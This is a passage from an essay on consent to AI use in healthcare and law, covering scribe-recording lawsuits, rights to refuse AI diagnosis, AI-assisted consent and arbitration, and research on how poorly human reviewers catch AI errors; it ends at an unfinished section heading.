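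Such a trial would have to be large. If 10% of patients normally fail to collect a prescription, researchers would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if they randomised whole clinics instead of individuals. A large hospital network could still do this in a few months.

If patients behaved the same with and without the notice, the trust penalty would largely be a product of asking people about hypothetical doctors, and hospitals would lose their main excuse for not disclosing AI use. If patients sought second opinions about AI diagnoses but ignored AI scheduling, that would be good evidence of which uses are material. It would be more worrying if patients collected fewer prescriptions, and the hospital would need to follow their health to learn whether they had avoided unnecessary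 treatment or missed treatment they needed. Repeating the trial with the same notice a year or two later would show whether the reaction was fading.

Law firms could run a simpler version by varying the notice in their engagement letters and recording how many clients sign, ask questions or request a lower fee. The effect of finding out afterwards is harder to measure, because no hospital could ethically hide its use of AI in order to reveal it later. But many hospitals have already used AI without telling patients, so researchers could compare how patients behave before and after they learn of it, for example from a news report about their hospital.

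## Whether people can refuse, and who asks them

A patient who learns that her hospital uses AI can act on that knowledge only if she has another option for care. Suppose a woman with a suspected fracture arrives at the only emergency department within an hour's drive and learns from a consent form that software will read her X-ray. She can sign or go home with her arm untreated. She would sign to get the X-ray whether or not she accepted the software, so her signature shows almost nothing about whether she accepts it.

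### Consent at the front door

Spector-Bagdady and London use the term "front-door consent" for forms like this one. Before a patient sees a doctor, she has to accept terms about billing, data security and other matters, and if she rejects any of them she can't be treated at that clinic. The forms are so long that few patients read or understand them. They write that the resulting consent is coerced and often unwitting.

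"Coerced" is too strong for some of these terms, since a hospital has to make many decisions for all its patients at once. Hospitals don't ask patients to approve sterilisation procedures, for example. Spector-Bagdady and London accept this, and distinguish choices that depend on a patient's own values from features of the hospital that affect all its patients. Talking to a mental health chatbot before a first therapy appointment depends on the patient's values, so the clinic should ask the patient first, and it also needs evidence that the chatbot works. An automatic sepsis warning is a feature of the hospital, so the hospital needs evidence that it works but doesn't need each patient's agreement.

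A line about AI in the admission form is a poor way to get consent for either an ambient scribe or an AI-managed scan queue. The patient gets no real chance to refuse the scribe, even though the clinic could easily do without it, and she is asked to agree to a scan queue that she can't avoid.

### Tools that nobody can switch off

Lawyers are starting to lose the ability to offer clients a choice about AI. The AI guide from the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, encourages them to give clients notice and a right to opt out when they put ordinary confidential information into a business-grade AI tool. For sensitive personal information, it suggests stronger safeguards, informed consent or both. But the guide also notes that as generative AI becomes part of ordinary software, lawyers may find it infeasible to disable some features. In that case, it encourages them to use the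 safeguards of enterprise-grade products, where possible, to compensate for the loss of client choice.

In the lawsuit *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs allege that Google switched on Gemini features by default to analyse people's email, chats and meetings without their informed consent (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). If a lawyer's email program did this, it could analyse a client's messages without the lawyer or the client having decided that it should.

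Safeguards are a reasonable substitute for choice about data, because a client has much less to object to if the vendor can't keep her messages or train on them. But these safeguards don't prevent errors of judgment by the AI. Suppose an email program summarises a client's long message and leaves out her refusal to sign any settlement with a confidentiality clause. A lawyer who reads only the summary may negotiate the wrong deal, however secure the program is. The client could change lawyers, but the next one probably uses the same program. A lawyer can still make a promise about her own work, such as that she will read every message from the client in full.

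### Is there a right to refuse AI?

Ploug and Holm argued in 2020 for a patient's right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They gave two reasons besides the concerns about the future that Hatherley rejected. The first is that doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it, and AI could disrupt this. The second is that AI systems can be biased, and too opaque for patients to tell whether the bias affects them.

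Concerns about values are a persuasive reason to let patients refuse software that recommends treatments, but a weak reason to let them refuse software that looks for fractures. Bias gives some patients a much better case than others. A woman whose ethnic group barely appears in the training data has a good reason to want a human to read her scan, but for a patient from a well-represented group, the software may be less biased than the human. Concerns about the future are the weakest basis for a right to refuse, because one patient's refusal will do very little to keep radiologists in work.

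Competent adults may already refuse any treatment, including one that would save their lives. The dispute is about what they can demand instead. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion cannot require a surgeon to operate without blood. The right to refuse AI diagnosis that Ploug and Holm propose is useful only if the hospital must provide a diagnosis by humans, which requires staff and money.

In the Swedish method of breast screening, about 90% of mammograms are read by one radiologist instead of two, so 10,000 women require about 11,000 readings instead of 20,000. Each woman who refuses the software therefore adds 0.9 readings on average. If 1% refuse, that adds 90 readings, which the radiologists would hardly notice. If 10% refuse, the share who rejected AI tools in the prostate cancer survey, that adds 900, an increase of about 8%. A clinic could absorb that while it still had enough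 radiologists, but a few years later it might have stopped hiring them and be unable to do the extra readings.

Those extra readings are also unfair to other patients if they lengthen everyone's wait. The simplest answer is for the patient who refuses to wait instead, provided the delay is no longer than the extra work requires and does not endanger her. A surcharge would be worse, because only richer patients could afford to refuse.

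Some patients would also be worse off for refusing. That alone doesn't override their right to refuse, since adults may make choices that are bad for their health. The harm matters much more when someone refuses on another person's behalf. A parent who declines software that finds many more tumours may expose the child to serious harm, and doctors don't have to accept every such decision.

Ploug and Holm also proposed a right to contest an AI diagnosis, which would mean much less work for hospitals because humans would re-examine only the disputed cases. Patients would be told how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs and how work is divided between it and health professionals, and could then challenge the result. This would satisfy most people who worry about mistakes, but not someone who objects to being judged by a machine at all. For diagnostic software that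 hospitals have tested well, a right to contest seems appropriate, along with a right to refuse in advance wherever a human alternative still exists.

### When refusal would mean worse care

When a patient refuses a useful tool, the professional should first find out why, because a promise to delete the audio, or to form an opinion before seeing the software's, may resolve the objection.

If the patient still wants to refuse, she needs to know what she would risk by refusing. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), California's Supreme Court held that a doctor must explain the material risks of declining a recommended test. The patient had repeatedly put off a Pap smear and died of cervical cancer. For breast screening, a doctor could say that in the Swedish trial the software was associated with about one extra cancer found for every 700 women screened, and that some of these cancers might never have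 caused harm. Many women could reasonably refuse based on those figures.

The doctor should then provide the best care she can without the tool, as long as that care is competent, and record the patient's decision. A family doctor who can't read retinal photographs, for example, should refer the patient to an eye specialist, even if the wait is long.

Lawyers can usually respect a refusal more easily, because the client can pay for people to do the work instead. If a team can review 50 documents an hour by hand, 20,000 documents take 400 hours, and the lawyer should give the client that estimate before the client decides. If the client will neither pay for those hours nor allow the software, the lawyer may have to withdraw because she can't do the work competently on those terms.

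### The lawsuits over ambient scribes

In several lawsuits, patients say that nobody gave them the chance to refuse an ambient scribe. Consent should be easy to handle in this case, because a patient can refuse a scribe with almost no downside.

de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, describes the complaint that Jose Saucedo brought in San Diego Superior Court. According to the complaint, Sharp began using a scribe from the company Abridge in April 2025, and Saucedo had an appointment at one of its clinics that July. He says he learned of the recording only when he read his medical notes. They stated that he had been advised of it and had consented, which he says never happened. The complaint alleges that the scribe inserted such statements into charts automatically, and estimates that more than 100,000 patients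 may have been recorded. It also says that the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told Saucedo that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and a court order barring use of the tool without proper consent. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to its recording. According to ArcaMax, the suit cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which would come to $500 million if there were one violation for each of 100,000 patients. Sharp has said it cannot comment on pending litigation.

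These remain allegations. Patients brought a similar suit in April 2026, and EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* later described the Sharp case as still open. No ruling on whether the claims are true appears to have been reported since.

The April suit is against two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, as TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports. The claims rest on state privacy laws, the federal Wiretap Act and intrusion on the patients' privacy, according to HIPAA Journal. Abridge again supplied the scribe. EMARKETER points out that Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for asking permission, which, if the allegations are true, the health systems' clinicians did not use.

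Similar suits have since appeared elsewhere. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports one under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 29 November 2026) reports another in Ohio, in which a parent whose two children received care at Dayton Children's Hospital, including mental health services, says that nobody mentioned the scribe. The complaint also alleges that Abridge used recordings to improve its products and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent to this. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

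Lin (2026) reports in *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* that mental health professionals at Kaiser, a large health system, want more safeguards on a tool that records appointments.

### What courts have decided so far

The early rulings mostly concern other kinds of recording, and most decide only whether a case may continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether the conduct it describes would break the law. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a federal court in California let a claim proceed in November 2025 against a company whose AI analysed customers' phone calls for the businesses they rang. The company argued that it was merely an extension of the business that took the call. The judge disagreed, because the company allegedly could use the conversations for its own purposes and had done so.

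By that reasoning, a clinic's scribe is more likely to count as an eavesdropper if its vendor can use the recordings to improve its products. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that another federal judge in California partly followed the same reasoning in August 2026, allowing claims of real-time interception and third-party eavesdropping to proceed against the meeting notetaker Otter.ai.

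In January 2026, a court in Illinois reached the opposite result in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, where a patient complained that an AI phone service had transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. The judge dismissed the claim because the federal Wiretap Act exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business, and analysing calls with AI was this provider's business. The patient had not sued under any state law, and Farley and Saladrigas expect later plaintiffs to favour states with their own wiretapping laws.

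One ruling does concern an AI medical scribe, although consent was not the issue. Gail Raphael's doctor at a clinic in Washington State withdrew from her care at the end of a video appointment, and she asked for the scribe's recording. On 7 August 2026 a trial judge held that she had no right to it under the state's health information law, because the clinic used it only for the administrative purpose of preparing notes. Henry, in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, calls the ruling a win for physicians. The American Medical Association had supported the clinic.

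This ruling could make disputes like Saucedo's harder to settle. If a note records consent and the patient denies giving it, the recording is the best evidence of who is right. A patient in Washington may be unable to get the recording just by asking, and a vendor may delete it within weeks. Without it, the patient has to contradict a medical record that the scribe helped write. A clinic could avoid the problem by having the patient confirm her agreement on a screen before the recording starts, and by not letting the scribe write the sentence about consent.

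All these cases are about recording people. Patients who sue over a recording may be able to claim a fixed sum without proving that it injured them, which makes such cases much easier to bring than the informed consent claim of Cohen's prostate patient. A hospital that ran a diagnostic model on patients' scans without telling them would face little risk under wiretapping law, so the lawsuits will probably make clinics more careful about asking permission to record than to delegate judgment to AI.

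### Letting AI ask for consent

Professionals may also want to delegate the task of asking for consent to an AI system. In 2024 Allen, Earp and colleagues proposed "Consent-GPT", a language model that would explain an operation to a patient, answer questions and document the conversation. Surgeons already delegate much of this work to junior doctors, often with poor results. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) cites evidence that junior doctors frequently know too little about the procedure, and that some patients are asked only on the morning of surgery or moments before it. In a survey of 550 British surgeons, 49% finished the consent discussion in ten minutes or less.

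A chatbot could let a patient take as long as she liked, at home and in her own language, and leave a full transcript. It could also make refusal easier, because she can close an app two weeks before surgery without disappointing anyone, while a patient in a hospital gown with the surgeon waiting finds it hard to say no.

The main objections are that language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods and may not identify the risks that matter to a particular patient. The hospital also saves less time if a clinician has to check every conversation. The proposal's supporters would therefore delegate only part of the process. A clinician would still judge whether the patient is competent and choosing freely, make sure the information meets the legal standard, and be responsible for the consent. That division is sensible, but it requires the clinician to have a real conversation with the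 patient. A surgeon who only glances at the transcript and the signature can't tell that a patient agreed because her husband was sitting beside her.

*Is Consent-GPT valid?* tested what the public thinks of the idea by asking 376 British adults to read about Robin, who needs surgery to remove the gallbladder. Everyone read the same conversation about the operation's risks, benefits and alternatives, but the researchers told each person at random that Robin was talking to the surgeon, a junior doctor or Consent-GPT. In each version the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating.

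| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly agreed that the consent was valid | 86.3% | 88.6% | 62.8% |
| Somewhat agreed | 11.3% | 7.6% | 24.8% |
| Strongly agreed that they would be satisfied with the process | 88.7% | 81.7% | 45.5% |
| Support for suing over a complication Robin had been told about (median, 0 to 100) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Support for suing over one Robin had not been told about | 75 | 71 | 81 |

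Most participants accepted consent through AI as valid, but 35.5% said they would not be satisfied with it. One participant thought a doctor in the room might have noticed signs that Robin had more questions. Support for suing depended far more on whether Robin had been warned of the complication than on who gave the warning.

People rated the doctors' consent higher even though Robin could use Consent-GPT at any time for two weeks and had only ten minutes with either doctor, on the morning of the operation. They may have been undervaluing time to think, or they may have been right that a chatbot can't give what a person can. In either case, nearly everyone approved of a rushed talk just before surgery, so the ratings are a poor guide to whether a patient has understood and chosen freely. They are better evidence that a hospital using such a system should let patients ask for a human instead.

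A person should ask for consent to the use of AI, because the request would be particularly awkward coming from an AI system. A patient who objects to software in her care would have to tell the software, and the hospital that wants her agreement would have chosen how the software replies.

### A machine decision that both sides choose

Arbitration can offer a freer choice. Parties to a dispute often agree to let a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. It planned to extend the service to other industries and larger claims in 2026.

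Both parties have to opt in, and if either declines, a human arbitrator can decide the case in the usual way. The AI system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can check that the summaries are accurate. It then analyses the dispute and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. This is deciding subject to review on the five-step scale, the same step as the algorithm in the MRI case. The difference is that everyone affected here knows about the delegation and has agreed to it.

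A contractor and a supplier arguing over an unpaid invoice are in a much better position to consent than most patients. They know what question the AI system will decide, neither is ill or in a hurry, and either can keep the human arbitrator by saying no. A patient's hospital has usually already chosen the software and can run it without anyone else's agreement.

The arrangement would be much less appealing if people made the choice earlier. Suppose a large building company put a clause requiring the AI arbitrator in every contract it offered small subcontractors. A roofer who needed the work would sign, perhaps without reading the clause, and find out what he had agreed to only when the company refused to pay him.

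## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

An arbitrator who reviews an AI-drafted award is supposed to catch its mistakes, and hospitals and law firms promise that their own reviewers will do the same. Researchers can test this by giving professionals AI output with known errors and counting how many they correct. The results depend heavily on the reviewer and the kind of error, but few justify much confidence in human review.

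The main problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, which indicates how suspicious the image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

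| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, rather than to unaided readings, so right suggestions may account for part of the gap by improving accuracy. The system was also fictitious and wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. It is hard to tell which way this biased the results. Frequent errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious, but they may have been less careful because no real patient depended on their answers.

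In a smaller experiment, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that when the software marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. A false mark shows a specialist where to look, so she can examine the spot and dismiss it, but she has no such hint when the software overlooks an aneurysm.

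### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

One reason reviewers miss AI errors is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, observed it among 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. They called a physician deferential if she was right only in cases where the AI was also right. Among physicians who received a language model's explanation of the AI's answer, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher if they saw that answer before giving their own.

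Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. A reviewer who has approved two hundred outputs without finding a mistake reasonably concludes that checking seldom finds one. In Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the psychologist Sophie Nightingale points out that people who don't check never learn the truth, so they have no reason to question the tool.

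Time pressure makes people even less likely to check AI output. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warned students checked the summaries more often, but not the mathematics. Some said they had trusted the chatbot's mathematical ability, and some said they had checked less because of the time limit, which imitated a real deadline.

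Loss of skill could make reviewers worse at catching errors, because a doctor who seldom reads scans unaided may stop noticing when the software misreads one. The evidence for this is thin. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* covers a consultancy's report that dependence on machines is impairing junior lawyers' judgment, but the report relied on interviews with 16 senior people at law firms.

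A randomised trial with about 100 law students in Minnesota gave the opposite result. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* explains that one group used AI to write a memo summarising the law, then answered questions about the materials and applied them in a second memo without AI. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports that these students did better than those who had worked without AI from the start. The AI may have given them a clearer understanding of the law to build on. But the trial covered a single set of exercises, while the worry is that people will lose skills they stop practising for years.

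### Doctors given a language model's wrong advice

Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% on average and put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, while the physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% and put it first in 90.5%.

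Those averages understate the effect, because half the advice in the first group was sound. If the physicians scored 84.9% on the three unaltered cases, they scored about 62% on the other three (2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7). The training was not enough to prevent this effect, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken the course.

The physicians in the skin experiment seem to have resisted wrong advice much better. Xu and colleagues found that incorrect AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy but lowered that of 623 lay people, who had the simpler task of telling melanomas from harmless moles. Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' expertise, and medical students who did the physicians' task did defer more to the AI.

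Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. With AI, it was right about 33% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the images so that the AI would be right for about 79% of them. The physicians often failed to put the right answer first even when the AI had supplied it, so some of their resistance to bad advice may also have been resistance to advice in general.

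The doctors who benefit most from AI may also be the least able to check it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. In the skin experiment, the physicians who tended to defer to the AI had been less accurate than the others before they saw any AI output.

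### When patients' results contradict the AI

A doctor who accepts a wrong answer from an AI system might still correct it after seeing how her patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups, so the labels did not predict who would benefit from it.

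In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 − 20), but they averaged 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The doctors' ratings averaged 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and 47.2 for the other.

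This was partly because the labels affected what evidence the doctors collected. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. To discover that the drug did nothing, she had to compare the treated patients with the six or seven she left untreated, of whom four or five recovered.

That can't be the whole explanation, because she also overrated the drug for the 30 "less sensitive" patients, where treating about 11 and leaving 19 untreated gave her a much fairer comparison. Whether or not AI is involved, people often believe a useless treatment works when most patients get better anyway. The effect of the labels was the difference between the two groups' ratings, about 20 points in each experiment.

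Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying this result to real clinics. The doctors in the study lacked the patient histories they would normally have. They also did not know whether anyone had validated the system, so many probably assumed that someone had. But the task was easier than practice in one respect, because the doctors learned the outcome of every decision immediately, which rarely happens in a clinic, where they may never learn it.

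### When doctors and AI do better together

In other trials, AI has improved doctors' work. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed their agreements and disagreements and critiqued each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first.

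An earlier trial of 50 physicians, published in 2024, found almost no benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with a language model scored 76%, against 74% for those without. Both trials used the same cases and scoring, and the models performed about equally well on their own. Everett and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement in the later trial to the way clinicians and AI worked together. This is plausible, since a list of disagreements shows the clinician what to think about, but the clinicians in the later trial may also have been more used to AI.

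Neither trial showed people and AI together doing better than the AI alone. In the 2026 trial, the AI scored about 90% unaided, not significantly different from the score of clinicians who used it. Vinas and colleagues cite research in which the combination did better than either alone, but note that this research usually involved AI with low error rates. A combination should do best when people and the AI make different mistakes. In the skin experiment, the AI tended to be better at spotting subtle signs of disease, while people were better with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the photograph.

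### Lawyers' review is mostly unmeasured

No comparable figure exists for how many AI errors lawyers catch. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reviews New York's rules on AI in the courts and the research behind them. Existing studies measure how often particular legal tools fail, but not how likely a lawyer is to notice the failures. The rules nevertheless treat careful human review as sufficient protection.

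Court records show that some AI errors get past lawyers. By May 2026, a database described by Scientific American listed more than 1,400 cases in which courts had dealt with AI errors, and it was growing by 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Some of these cases involved filings by people without a lawyer. Nobody knows how many false citations lawyers removed before filing, so these numbers can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The database also mostly contains the errors that are easiest to prove, such as citations to nonexistent cases, which an opposing lawyer can quickly check.

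Reviewers are more likely to miss subtler mistakes. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that research tools produce text that sounds reasonable but often cite real cases for principles those cases don't support. A lawyer has to read the case to catch the error. Omissions are even harder to catch, because if an AI-drafted brief leaves out the controlling decision, nothing in the brief shows that it's missing. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, so reading the output can't fulfil the duty to review it.

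The Minnesota trial provides limited evidence about lawyers' revisions. In its last task, every student used AI to revise the second memo. According to TaxProf Blog, AI tended to improve weak drafts and worsen the best ones. The best students apparently accepted changes they should have rejected.

### How many errors get through

If an AI system errs at rate *e* and a reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors, then a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all outputs still contains an error after review. Suppose 2% of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of those 20 errors misses 6. A reviewer catching errors at the rate of the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study (45.5%) would miss about 11, and one catching them at the rate of the inexperienced radiologists (19.8%) would miss about 16.

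A reviewer can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If she does this to 1% of the 980 correct outputs, she adds about 10 errors, so 16 remain after review instead of 6. If *f* is the share of correct outputs she spoils, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. In this example, review adds more errors than it removes once *f* exceeds 14 ÷ 980, or about 1.4%. This helps explain why doctors who work with a very accurate system often fail to beat it. But errors differ in severity, and stopping one lethal dose is worth many needless corrections.

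Reviewers also catch some types of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. Professionals should know their own rules better, but the pattern probably holds for them too.

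Suppose the 20 errors consist of ten swapped digits and ten misunderstandings of the rules. At these rates, about 2 of the swapped digits and 7 of the misunderstandings would get through. As AI systems make fewer careless slips, a larger share of the remaining errors will be the kind reviewers miss, so a reviewer's detection rate could fall even if she works as hard as before.

### Minutes per item

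A reviewer's time matters most when her check consists of separate steps. Suppose a lawyer is reviewing a memo that cites ten cases, one of the citations is false, and looking up a case and reading the relevant passage takes three minutes. If she picks citations at random and always recognises a false one, her chance of catching it depends only on how many she has time to check.

| Minutes per memo | Citations checked | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Total time |
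| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | 2 (10%) | 18 | 50 hours |
| 15 | 5 of 10 | 10 (50%) | 10 | 250 hours |
| 21 | 7 of 10 | 14 (70%) | 6 | 350 hours |
| 30 | 10 of 10 | 20 (100%) | 0 | 500 hours |

Each error takes 25 hours to find. If the AI improves until only 2 memos in 1,000 contain a false citation, each one will take 250 hours to find, and the firm will be strongly tempted to stop checking. Williams mentions a related "verification-value paradox", in which checking the output uses up most of the time that AI saved.

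Real reviewers are less predictable than the table suggests. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between how long workers took and how accurate they were. After adjusting for age, attitudes to AI and other differences, they found that slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Extra time can't help much with an error the reviewer doesn't understand, or an omission that checking citations wouldn't reveal.

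### A second checker

A second reviewer who also catches 70% of errors should reduce the 6 remaining errors to about 2 (20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8), but only if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If both miss the same errors, perhaps because neither knows about a recent change in the law, nearly all 6 remain. If the second reviewer catches one in five of the errors the first missed, about 5 remain.

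Two radiologists' judgments are reasonably close to independent when each reads a scan without knowing the other's opinion, but a partner who skims a memo that a trusted colleague has already approved is anchored by both the approval and the AI's answer.

Firms may prefer to check for errors with a second AI system, which is cheap and doesn't get tired. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs to which they had added citation errors. GPT-5, working through several steps for each excerpt, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55%. Together these figures imply that about three in five of its alarms were false. All the models did poorly on subtle errors. Newer models probably do better, but a lawyer who keeps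 receiving false alarms may start to ignore the alarms altogether.

An AI checker may also share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Two copies of one model learned from the same data, and even different models may have learned the same mistake from the same websites. If neither has access to a commercial legal database, neither can confirm what an obscure case says. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often models share errors, so multiplying two models' error rates together is not a reliable way to estimate how often both will be wrong.

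A checker is even less independent if it sees the first answer. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases for signs that their AI had copied the clinicians. The AI was supposed to list its own diagnoses independently, but when it received a clinician's three diagnoses first, its list contained all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A program that looks up each citation in an official database would be a more independent check than a second opinion from a similar model, because it relies on different evidence.

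### Remedies for weak review

Asking professionals to form a view before seeing the AI's answer is the remedy with the most direct evidence, but the results are mixed. It reduced deference in the skin experiment, though final accuracy was about the same in either order. In the 2026 trial with American clinicians, overall scores did not differ significantly, but those who saw the AI first scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Both results make sense if the AI is usually right, because deferring to it then improves accuracy on average. The case for forming a view first is stronger for errors that only an independent reader would catch. Clinicians in the trial who answered first also took about a minute longer per case, although that difference was not significant. A radiologist who must read every scan in full before opening the software's output saves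 no reading time.

Another remedy is to show how uncertain the system is, so that reviewers can spend their time where errors are likely. In the memo example, suppose the AI marks 200 memos as doubtful, and 16 of the 20 errors are in them. The lawyer can check every citation in those memos in 100 hours and catch 16 errors, instead of spending 350 hours on all the memos and catching 14. But if the marks are no better than chance, those 200 memos will contain only about 4 errors. Williams cites evidence that legal models' stated confidence often doesn't match their accuracy.

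General warnings are less effective. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Explanations can also make AI errors harder to catch. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong about a mole, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only its answer and a confidence figure, and by 21.1 points if they read a language model's explanation. The researchers did not test the same answer without the confidence figure, so the figure may not be the reason for the smaller fall.

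There are good reasons to limit reviewers' workloads, but little direct evidence that limits work. A lawyer who spends seven hours a day on memos like those above can check 14 in full. If the firm expects 40, she has ten and a half minutes for each and will catch about a third of the errors, however conscientious she is. A limit gives her time to review properly but doesn't ensure that she does. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, a lawyer filed documents with invented material even though his or her firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

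Rewarding reviewers for accuracy has had inconsistent effects. In a Wharton School experiment described in Scientific American, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced their deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it. Beck and colleagues found no benefit from a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers. They also found that workers rejected fewer AI answers when they had to supply the right figure themselves. A hospital that makes doctors justify every override, but never an acceptance, may discourage overrides in the same way.

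Planted errors are the least tested of these remedies, but they would measure how often reviewers catch errors, which is needed to judge all the others. Most of the experiments in this section tested reviewers by giving them answers the researchers knew were wrong. A hospital could do the same with its own staff, provided that any planted errors they missed were removed before reaching a patient. If a clinic planted 100 errors over several months and its doctors caught 70, it could be fairly confident that the true catch rate for such errors was between about 60% and 80%. Some of the planted errors would have to be subtle, or the result would overstate how well the doctors catch errors. The practice might also keep reviewers alert, since adding 30 planted errors to 1,000 outputs with 20 real ones would raise the frequency of errors from one in 50 to about one in 20.

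A clinic could give patients this figure. Laws that waive disclosure for reviewed messages, as California's does, could require clinics to provide it as a condition of the waiver. Some clinics would find the figure embarrassing, particularly if their reviewers caught 20% of errors, as the inexperienced radiologists did in 2023.

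## When human responsibility becomes nominal

A doctor's responsibility is nominal if she signed for a decision that she could not realistically have changed. A hospital can put a doctor's name on every report even if its reviewers catch only one error in five. If a patient is harmed, the licensing board and the court will look first at the doctor who signed, but how much blame she deserves depends on what she could have done about the error.

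### Four accounts of responsibility

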